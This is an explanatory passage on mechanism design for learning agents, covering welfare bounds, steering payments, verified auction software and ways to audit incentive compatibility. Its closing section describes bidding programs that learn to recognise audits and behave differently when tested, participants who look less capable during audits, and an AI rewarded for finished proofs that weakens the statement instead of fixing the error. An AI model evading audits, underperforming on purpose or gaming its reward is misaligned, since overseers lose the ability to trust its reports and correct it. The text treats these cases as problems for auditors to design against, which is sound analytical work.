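The designer can sometimes avoid this by leaving the pricing to participants who know the market better. Suppose a buyer and a seller may trade one item, and a coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whoever makes the offer does at least as well as under any other mechanism. Each has a half chance of making the offer, so their combined expected gain is at least half of what the best mechanism could achieve without a subsidy. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both uniform on [0,1], the average combined gain is 1/8, which is 89% of the best mechanism's 9/64.

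No mechanism in which the buyer and seller honestly report their value and cost can guarantee any fixed share for all priors. The revelation principle does not help, because a designer who lacks the prior cannot work out the offers for them. The rules of the coin toss never need updating, but the participants must know the current distribution and respond to it correctly.

### Welfare when bidders avoid regret

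Other guarantees, which concern welfare, assume little about how participants choose. In an auction, welfare is the item's value to whoever gets it. For a repeated first-price auction, a simple welfare bound holds as long as the bidders have low regret.

Let $v$ be the highest bidder value and $p_t$ the winning bid in round $t$. Consider what the bidder with value $v$ would have earned by always bidding $v/2$:

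- If that bid wins, it earns $v/2$, which is at least $v/2 - p_t$.
- If it loses, a rival has bid at least $v/2$. The price $p_t$ is then at least $v/2$, so a gain of zero is again at least $v/2 - p_t$.

With average price $\bar p$ and regret per round of at most $r$, this bidder's actual gain averages at least $v/2 - \bar p - r$. The others could have bid zero, so each of their gains averages at least $-r$. Welfare is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue, so for $n$ bidders

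$$\text{average welfare} \ge \frac{v}{2} - nr$$

With 100 allowed bids and values up to 1, exponential weights brings $r$ below 0.0043 after a million rounds. If there are two bidders and the higher value is 1, average welfare is then at least 0.49. This bound holds even if the bids never converge, and it doesn't require anybody to know a prior or use a mean-based algorithm.

The second-price auction has no such guarantee, even though it is truthful. In its bad equilibrium, the weaker bidder bids 1, the stronger bids 0, and neither has any regret. If their values are 0.01 and 1, welfare is 1% of the maximum. The half-value argument fails because a bidder can lose to a high bid without the seller receiving a high price. A guarantee is possible if bidders never bid above their values.

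Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, use the half-value bid to prove the same bound for equilibria, and describe how a randomised bid improves it. Suppose the bidder draws a bid $b$ between 0 and $(1 - 1/e)v$ with density $1/(v-b)$. Against a highest rival bid of $p$ within that range, the expected gain is

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v} (v-b)\cdot\frac{1}{v-b}\,db = \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)v - p$$

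The $v/2$ in the bound can be raised to about $0.63v$, because a bidder with low regret also does nearly as well as any fixed random mixture of bids. Outcomes can be much better than this minimum. The equilibrium Vickrey worked out for two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2] achieves about 98% of the maximum welfare.

### The general condition

Roughgarden introduced a general version of this argument in 2009, and Syrgkanis and Tardos adapted it to mechanisms. A mechanism is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if every participant $i$ has a fallback action $b_i^*$ such that, for all possible actions $b$,

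$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT} - \mu\,\text{Rev}(b)$$

Here OPT is the highest possible welfare and Rev is the designer's revenue. The fallback may depend on the participant's own value and their part in the best outcome, but not on others' current actions. If all participants have low regret, average welfare is at least $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$ of the maximum, minus a vanishing amount. The first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, with the half-value bid as the fallback.

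A designer can check this condition for one auction and extend the result to many. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) proves that holding several $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth mechanisms at once preserves both numbers, as long as items do not become more valuable in combination. Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore keep the 63% guarantee. If each bidder values only the best item they win, holding the auctions in sequence raises $\mu$ by 1, which halves the guarantee to about 32%.

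The guarantee can be much weaker when bidders want whole packages. Suppose 100 bidders each want a different item, worth 1 to them, and two others each value the full set of 100 items at 1. If the two package bidders bid 1 and everyone else bids 0, one package bidder wins everything and welfare is 1 instead of 100, yet no one can gain by changing only their own bid. Hartline describes a rule that ranks each bid by its amount divided by the square root of the number of items. A bid of 1 for 100 items counts as 0.1, so a single-item bidder can win by bidding slightly more than 0.1. In this setting, the rule raises the equilibrium guarantee from 1% to 10%, before multiplying by 63% to account for uncertainty about others' bids.

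### What a welfare bound leaves out

Welfare can be high while revenue is low. In the earlier example of two bidders with value 1 who always matched each other's bids, neither had any regret and welfare was at its maximum, but the seller received only 0.46 on average. The 63% welfare bound for first-price auctions therefore does not guarantee the seller's revenue.

These bounds don't address fairness either. If two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.99 and the first wins every round, welfare is maximal but the second bidder gets nothing. Measuring welfare by willingness to pay also gives more weight to people with more money.

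Some programs violate the assumption. Two Q-learners that both keep bidding 0.30, as in the earlier example, have a regret of 0.30 per round, so the theorem does not apply to them. Patient participants can also have high regret on purpose. A buyer who refuses a good price to get a lower one later has high regret by the usual measure, which takes the seller's prices as given.

### When participants come and go

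The welfare bounds above assume a stable population, because regret compares a learner with one fixed action over the whole series. Suppose a bidder wants either of two equally good items each round. In the first half, a rival bids heavily for item A and nobody else wants B. Then a new rival, who wants only B, replaces the first. Always bidding for the same item would win half the time, so a bidder who wins half the time has no regret, even though switching items would have won nearly every round.

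*Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) therefore requires low *adaptive regret*, or low regret over every long stretch of rounds. Algorithms that achieve this give less weight to the distant past. The mean-based buyers who received free items and then paid more than the items were worth would not meet this requirement, because they had large regret over the second half of the series.

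In Lykouris and colleagues' model, each participant leaves after each round with probability $p$ and is replaced by a newcomer, who may have any values. The proof compares bidders' gains with those from a good assignment of items that rarely changes. It can't use the best assignment, because one departure can change which item everyone should get. Instead, it rounds values down to a limited number of levels and assigns items starting with the highest values. This assignment achieves about half the maximum welfare and changes much less often. Combined with the half-value bid, it guarantees about a quarter of the maximum welfare for first-price auctions in which each bidder wants one item.

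The turnover rate this allows does not depend on the number of bidders. Let $\rho$ be the smallest positive value as a share of the largest, and let $\epsilon$ be the extra loss the designer will accept. By the paper's rough calculation, $p$ can be about

$$\frac{\rho^2\epsilon^2}{\log_{1+\epsilon}(1/\rho)}$$

If both are 0.1, the average bidder must stay for about 240,000 rounds. In a market with a million bidders, about four could be replaced every round. An advertiser who enters 5,000 auctions a day would have to stay for 48 days, which is plausible. But with the constants from the full proof and ten items, the required stay is up to about three billion rounds, or 1,800 years for the same advertiser. The theorem shows that turnover need not destroy welfare, but its numbers are too conservative for a platform to use in deciding how much turnover is safe.

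The welfare guarantee rises to about half of the optimum in larger markets, if there are enough copies of each item. Lykouris and colleagues can then use assignments from differentially private algorithms, whose results barely depend on any one person's data, so the assignments stay nearly the same when one person leaves. *Learning in Games* (2016) extends the changing-population result to a broader class of learning rules.

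### A policy for an agent without a prior

Some mechanisms depend on what a participant believes about the world. The main example in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, by Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, is a drug company that designs trials to persuade a regulator. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, and the company wants as many approvals as possible.

If everyone knows that a third of drugs are good, the company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. Half of the recommended drugs are then good, just enough for the regulator to approve them, so two thirds of all drugs pass. If the share of good drugs later falls to a quarter, only 40% of the drugs recommended by the same trial are good, and a regulator who understands this approves none. The company could still get half of all drugs approved by recommending only a third of the bad ones.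 If it recommended 30% of them, 47.5% of all drugs would pass, and the regulator would have a clear reason to approve because more than half of the recommended drugs would be good.

Camara and colleagues build such a safety margin into a mechanism that needs no prior. Before each trial, the company forecasts the drug's quality from the true quality of earlier drugs. It then picks the trial that works best if the regulator's response may fall short of the optimum by up to $\epsilon$. Over time, the company does nearly as well as with the best single trial design, chosen in hindsight. Its average shortfall is roughly proportional to

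$$\epsilon + \frac{\text{regulator's regret}}{\epsilon} + \text{forecasting error}$$

A larger margin costs more in itself but reduces the effect of the regulator's mistakes.

Ordinary regret is too weak a standard here. A regulator with private information about drugs could meet it while using that information after some kinds of trial and ignoring it after others. An early mistake by the company could then change the regulator's behaviour permanently. Camara and colleagues assume low *counterfactual internal regret*, which requires the agent to fully use its information whichever policy the designer chooses. If the agent knows more than the designer, part of the designer's loss remains in the long run.

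The company's trials depend on past drug quality but not on the regulator's past decisions. A regulator who thinks ahead therefore gains nothing by rejecting a drug to influence the next trial, which removes the ratchet effect. But the method works only if the true quality of every drug becomes known, including rejected ones, and it covers only one agent. In an auction, a patient bidder could still influence how rivals' programs learn, even if the seller's rules never responded to bids.

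### Paying learners to change course

Learners may reach a bad equilibrium. Strictly truthful randomised auctions can lead them to bid honestly, and payments are a more general way to steer them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina et al., 2023) studies a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay the players but not fine them.

Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose B, 0.5 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Learners who start at A may stay there. The mediator offers each player a small bonus $\alpha$ for choosing B, plus 1 more if the other player chooses A. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one player's gains are:

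| Other player's choice | Gain from A | Gain from B, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 |

B is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so any no-regret learner moves towards it. Once both choose B, the large payment is no longer due and the mediator pays only the bonus. The same formula works for any equilibrium in which players do not randomise, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

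A smaller bonus costs less but takes longer to work. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average payment and the share of rounds off target both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$ under the best compromise. For two players whose total regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, the theorem guarantees an average payment of at most 0.18 per player per round and at most 9% of rounds off target. Total spending still has to grow with time. With a fixed total budget, learners could stay at A except in rounds when the payments on offer made leaving worthwhile. They could collect more than 0.5 between them in each such round, so the budget would allow only a limited number of these rounds. In all the others they would stay at A, and their average regret would still shrink to zero.

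This method requires the mediator to know the players' payoffs, which a designer often does not. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for games in which each player chooses once, at the same time as the others. The principal offers different payments, infers the payoffs from the players' responses, and then steers the players. The ability to pay is important here. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) cites *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) for impossibility results about a player who tries to steer a learner only through its own actions.

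Yorulmaz and Başar extended the steering of players with unknown payoffs to games with several stages, in which the mediator sees only what actually happened. Their algorithm simultaneously learns the payoffs, calculates the best equilibrium for the mediator's own goal and steers players to it. The distance from the target shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, but average payments shrink only like $T^{-1/8}$, so cutting them to a tenth takes about 100 million times as many rounds. The mediator also labels rounds with different "contexts", and the theorem assumes that each player's program learns separately within each one, which ordinary bidding software may not do.

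Steering also works for a mediator with bad intentions. The target has to be an equilibrium, but it can be unfair or inefficient. The bidder who paid a rival's program 0.01 per auction to bid zero used much the same method, and the seller lost all its revenue.

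## Can a guarantee be checked again while the mechanism runs?

Even the guarantees that hold for learning participants have conditions, such as low regret or slow turnover. A designer who relies on one needs to know whether its conditions hold today. Re-verification means checking again, after deployment, that a guarantee and its assumptions still hold. It involves four separate checks:

1. The software follows the published rules.
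2. The theorem follows from its premises.
3. The premises still describe the participants.
4. No participant can currently gain by departing from the behaviour the designer intended.

A check of code or a proof can stay valid for years because neither changes until somebody edits it, but participants can change without telling anyone.

### Checking the software and the proof

An auction with a sound proof can still run on faulty software. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, addressed this with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. They proved that in a VCG auction for several items, where bidders can bid on packages, every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome. This isn't obvious, because bids can tie. If two bidders each offer 2 for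 item A or 2 for item B, swapping the items gives an equally valuable result, and the rules have to pick one.

Caminati and colleagues defined the winning bids twice, once as a designer would on paper (the set of bids with the highest total) and once as an algorithm, and proved that the two definitions agree. The proof assistant Isabelle then generated the auction software from the verified definitions, so the software is correct if the definitions and Isabelle are. This work did not cover truthfulness, but *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2016) presents a machine-checked proof of Vickrey's theorem for a single item.

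Such proofs used to need specialists, but in *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) had a language model write them in a proof language called Lean. By July 2026 the project had formalised 20 papers on economics and computation, including work on auctions. At list prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,400 in model usage, or about $900 each. Garg found small errors, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal mistakes.

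Software verification also takes less work than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. The new proofs are narrower, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 test programs cannot crash on any input under 64 MB, within a model of one type of computer. Auction software could have such a proof and still charge every winner double. A designer would also have to prove that it charges the right price, as the Isabelle approach does.

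The difficulty of an auction proof is no longer much of an obstacle either. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Caminati and colleagues remark that leading auction theorists trust their important theorems but worry that the theory is insufficient, especially for complicated auctions or where its usual assumptions fail. Reducing the effort a proof takes does little to address that insufficiency.

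*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a small example of how a valid proof can be useless. A program had to formalise the false step "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right answer is 45), and it declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so anything follows from that condition, and the proof checker accepts the false statement. Similarly, a theorem about myopic bidders is still valid in a market where every bidder is patient, but it applies to nobody there. Lean would also have accepted Roughgarden's theorem about Ethereum's fees, because a producer who publishes empty blocks violates a premise of the proof, not a step in it.

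Formal proofs help indirectly, because a proof checker requires every premise to be stated. Garg's system lists any assumption that a paper left out. In one case, a strict inequality held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1. A designer could use such a list to decide what to monitor, but it would not include actions missing from the model.

Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what the designer intended. Garg calls this the main bottleneck. Language models do most of this checking in that project, and they may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the statement. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

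### Do the premises still describe the participants?

Some premises are easy to monitor. Suppose the designer assumed that bidders' values were uniform on [0, 1], but they later become uniform on [0, 0.6]. By a standard statistical bound, about 50 independent honest bids are enough to distinguish the two distributions with 95% confidence. If the upper limit fell only to 0.95, the same bound would require about 3,000 bids.

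Checking the prior against bids works only if the bids are honest. Bids uniform on [0, 0.6] could mean that values have fallen to that range, or that values are still uniform on [0, 1] and every bidder has started bidding 40% below their value. No amount of bid data can distinguish the two cases. The seller should lower the reserve price to 0.3 if values have fallen, but doing so would reward bidders who are shading their bids to bring the reserve down. So the seller also has to check whether bidding honestly is still in the bidders' interest.

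Bids reveal even less about patience, side payments or which firms use the same bidding program. A designer needs other evidence for those, such as ownership records, payment data or the programs themselves.

A mechanism can also pass every design-time check and still behave differently once participants learn. *Adaptive Participation Under Statically Equivalent Incentives in Distributed Demand Response Systems* (2026) studies schemes that pay electricity users to adjust their consumption. It examines whether two payment rules that static validation cannot distinguish produce different results when participants learn, and found no earlier work on this question in the literature it surveyed. Evidence from auctions suggests that they can, since Kolumbus and Nisan's agents paid little more than half as much in second-price auctions as in first-price ones, although the two formats have the same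 equilibrium price.

### Estimating the gain from lying

The most direct check is to measure how much a participant could gain by misreporting. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, show how to do this from a sample of participants' values, without knowing the distribution they come from:

1. Choose a finite set of possible true values and false reports.
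2. For each pair, calculate the average gain from the false report over the sampled values of the other bidders, assuming that they report honestly.
3. Take the largest average gain as the estimate.

Testing only a coarse set of reports can miss the most profitable misreport, because a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction has a value of 0.6, and the highest rival values in four sampled auctions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A truthful bid of 0.6 gains nothing. Bidding 0.2 wins one auction and bidding 0.4 wins two, and each gains 0.1 on average. A bid just above 0.3, which a test of only these bids would miss, wins the same two auctions as 0.4 and gains almost 0.15.

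Balcan and colleagues proved that a fine enough grid misses little if the distribution of values is not too concentrated, because the winning thresholds are then spread out and few fall between any two neighbouring grid points. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A statistical test can support the claim that participants do not gain on average by lying against a given population of rivals. It cannot confirm the stronger claim that honesty is a dominant strategy, which covers every possible set of rival reports, including some that may never appear in a sample.

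A buyer can also test an auction from outside. Balcan and colleagues cite work by Sébastien Lahaie and others (2018) that estimates the truthfulness of advertising auctions from the buyer's side. Suppose a buyer raises its bids by 10% in a random half of auctions. Where it would have won anyway, the price it pays rises by 10% in a first-price auction but stays the same in a second-price auction with a fixed reserve. This comparison can't reveal whether the seller uses past bids to set future reserves if both halves feed into the same reserve, because both then face the same increase. To test for that, the buyer has to vary its bids between groups of auctions for which the seller calculates separate reserves.

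*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) considers participants who can submit reports and see the results but cannot inspect the rules. Exact testing is impractical because a single violation could occur in any combination of reports, and ten bidders with 100 possible reports each produce $10^{20}$ combinations. The paper therefore uses a weaker test, which distinguishes mechanisms close to a truthful one from those far from any truthful one. This test can help detect a badly designed mechanism, but it is less useful against participants who search for the rare cases in which lying benefits them.

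### How many observations does a certificate need?

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The gain from a false report is the difference between two payoffs, so it can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width $w = 2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the average gains from $k$ false reports to within $\epsilon$, all at once and with confidence $1-\delta$, takes

$$N = \frac{w^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

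independent observations. At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Precision | One false report | 100 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73,800 | 165,900 |
| 0.01, if honesty always earns exactly zero | 18,400 | 41,500 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 6,600 |

The middle row applies to first-price auctions in which nobody bids above their value. An honest bid in these auctions earns nothing, so the gain lies between 0 and 1.

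If participants change their learning rule every 10,000 rounds, and each round supplies one observation, a certificate precise to 0.01 is out of date before the designer can issue it. With all 10,000 rounds, the designer could estimate the gain from one false report to within 0.027, or the gain from each of 100 false reports to within 0.041. Neither estimate is precise enough to detect the 0.02 per round that the bidder gained by exaggerating under the halving rule.

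Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, but a particular lie may be much easier to measure. In any one round, the exaggerating bidder lost at most 0.1 and gained at most 0.2. These amounts are small, so about 550 independent observations would normally be enough to estimate the average to within 0.01. An auditor who already suspects a specific lie can therefore test it much faster than one who must rule out a long list of lies without knowing how variable their payoffs are.

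A more basic problem is that adaptive behaviour makes the observations dependent. A learning agent's bids depend on earlier results, so consecutive rounds resemble each other. If the correlation between gains in consecutive rounds is 0.99 and falls geometrically as rounds get further apart, 10,000 rounds estimate the average gain about as precisely as 50 independent ones.

Some lies are also profitable only because rivals adapt to them. Testing single rounds of a second-price auction would correctly show that no bid beats an honest one. But it would miss the gain that users in Kolumbus and Nisan's work made by lying to their own agents, because that gain came from teaching the rival's agent to bid low. To measure it, an auditor has to compare a whole series of auctions with the lie to another without it. Each pair of series gives only one observation, so live testing is impractical and simulation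 is the main option.

### Certifying the programs themselves

An auditor who can query a bidding program doesn't have to wait for real auctions to check whether users could gain by lying to it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that the most a user can gain by lying to a fixed program is what the program's best bid across all possible reports would earn, minus what its bid earns after an honest report. To calculate this, the auditor needs the program's bid for each report and a model of the rivals.

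Dube tried this on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in a simulated first-price auction against a rival bid drawn uniformly from 0 to 300. Without telling the models, Dube imposed a cap that reduced the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of that part. Most models bid half the reported value, which would be optimal without the cap. For a client with a value of 200, the cap turns a bid of 100 into 64, which earns 29.0 on average. If the same client claims a value of 380, the final bid is 100 and the average earnings rise to 33.3. Clients could gain by exaggerating their value with every model, and the whole experiment took only 625 queries.

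Dube proposes certificates that state an upper limit on the gain from lying, a confidence level, and the exact versions of the programs tested. If an update changes each program's bids by at most $\Delta$, the possible gain rises by at most $2Ln\Delta$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $L$ measures how sharply payoffs respond to bids. The designer adds a margin to the certified limit and tests again once the accumulated changes could raise the gain by more than that margin. With two participants, $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.02, each program's bids can change by a total of 0.005 before a new test is needed. Programs whose bids move by 0.001 in a weekly update need a new certificate about every five weeks. Learning agents whose bids move that much after every auction would need one about every five auctions.

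The formula also assumes that payoffs change smoothly with bids. In an ordinary auction, one extra cent can win the item, so the limit is safe only where averaging over rivals' bids smooths out such jumps. The designer also has to know about each update. Dube writes that a provider's "silent model update is an uncertified mechanism change".

Neural-network auctions need a similar test because their designers train them to be truthful on a sample of cases. The usual search for profitable lies can badly understate the gain from lying, as it did for RegretFormer. Michael Curry and others (2020) developed a way to certify such networks. If a network consists of linear pieces, an auditor can express the search for the best lie as an optimisation problem and solve it exactly, which gives the true maximum gain for one set of values. Dube recommends combining exact results like these with a statistical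 upper limit for the whole population, so that any error overstates the gain.

When exact methods are too slow, a designer can train an adversary, a program rewarded for finding profitable deviations. The adversary plays against copies of the participants' programs and can try strategies that last thousands of rounds, including lying to its own bidding agent. If it finds a profitable deviation, the guarantee has failed in that simulation, and the designer has an example to study. A failure to find one may only mean that the search was too weak. The adversary is also limited to the actions the simulation offers, so it would not discover side payments unless the designer had included them.

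### Audits, halts and the power to withdraw

Because no single test is enough, some authors propose permanent oversight. In the United Nations University article, Marwala recommends that every automated market operating at national or continental scale have a compulsory stress test and a named regulator who can withdraw the market. The article gives no figures for the cost or effect of these measures.

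Most of the available figures come from simulations. *AME* (2026) proposes a scheme for paying people who contribute to generative AI systems. Contributors put down a deposit and may lose it if a random audit finds a false report. In a simulation with 100 learning agents and 500 rounds, auditing every report and confiscating every liar's deposit brought honesty to 98.8%. The audits cost ten times as much as in the scheme the paper recommends. Auditing fewer reports requires larger penalties. If audits cover 10% of reports and always detect lies, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain from lying.

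This kind of audit works where someone can establish the truth afterwards, such as whether a hospital had an unreported patient-donor pair. Nobody can look up what an advertising slot was worth to a bidder, so an auditor of an ad auction has to test the bidder's incentives instead of checking the report.

Fast markets leave little time for human judgement. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that designers must put safeguards in place beforehand, because AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse. One such safeguard is a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move too far. US regulators reported that, during the crash, the price of the main stock-index future began to recover after a five-second halt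 in trading.

A circuit breaker responds only to visible disruption. It might stop Overture's bidding cycles or wild swings in a blockchain's fees. But it wouldn't stop trading if two sellers' programs held prices steadily above the competitive level, or if a losing bidder's agent stopped learning and revenue fell by half, because nothing sudden happens in either case.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest limiting the connections between agent markets and the wider economy, for example with a separate currency for agents. This could keep a failure nobody had predicted from spreading, but they note that a completely sealed market would be useless.

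Withdrawing a mechanism requires legal authority and a replacement. The Swiss government lacked that authority in its 3G auction. Suspending a kidney exchange would delay transplants, so its operator would need a tested alternative ready before giving a regulator the power to suspend it.

### Participants who learn to pass

Tests can change behaviour. Suppose a program gains 0.02 per round from a forbidden strategy, and an audit in 1% of rounds carries a fine of 3. The expected fine is 0.03 per round, so the strategy is unprofitable. If the program learns to recognise half the audits and avoids the strategy during them, the expected fine falls to 0.015 and the strategy becomes profitable. The program then uses it in 99.5% of all rounds, but the auditor sees it in only half of the audited rounds.

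If certain conditions tend to precede fines, the program learns through ordinary learning to behave differently under those conditions, even without any intention to deceive. An audit creates such conditions if it always takes place on the same day, uses unusual bids or lasts for a single round. Similarly, Tolmach and Klaus note that an AI system rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the error.

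Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by choosing rounds at random and copying the conditions of ordinary trading. They can also compare a program's answers to direct queries with its bids in the market. A difference shows that the certificate no longer describes the program that is bidding, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the program may have learned something new since the test.

If a designer cuts payments whenever an audit finds them generous, the ratchet effect returns, and patient participants have reason to look less capable during audits. Not using the results to set later payments removes that incentive, but the designer gives up some of the information the audits were meant to provide.
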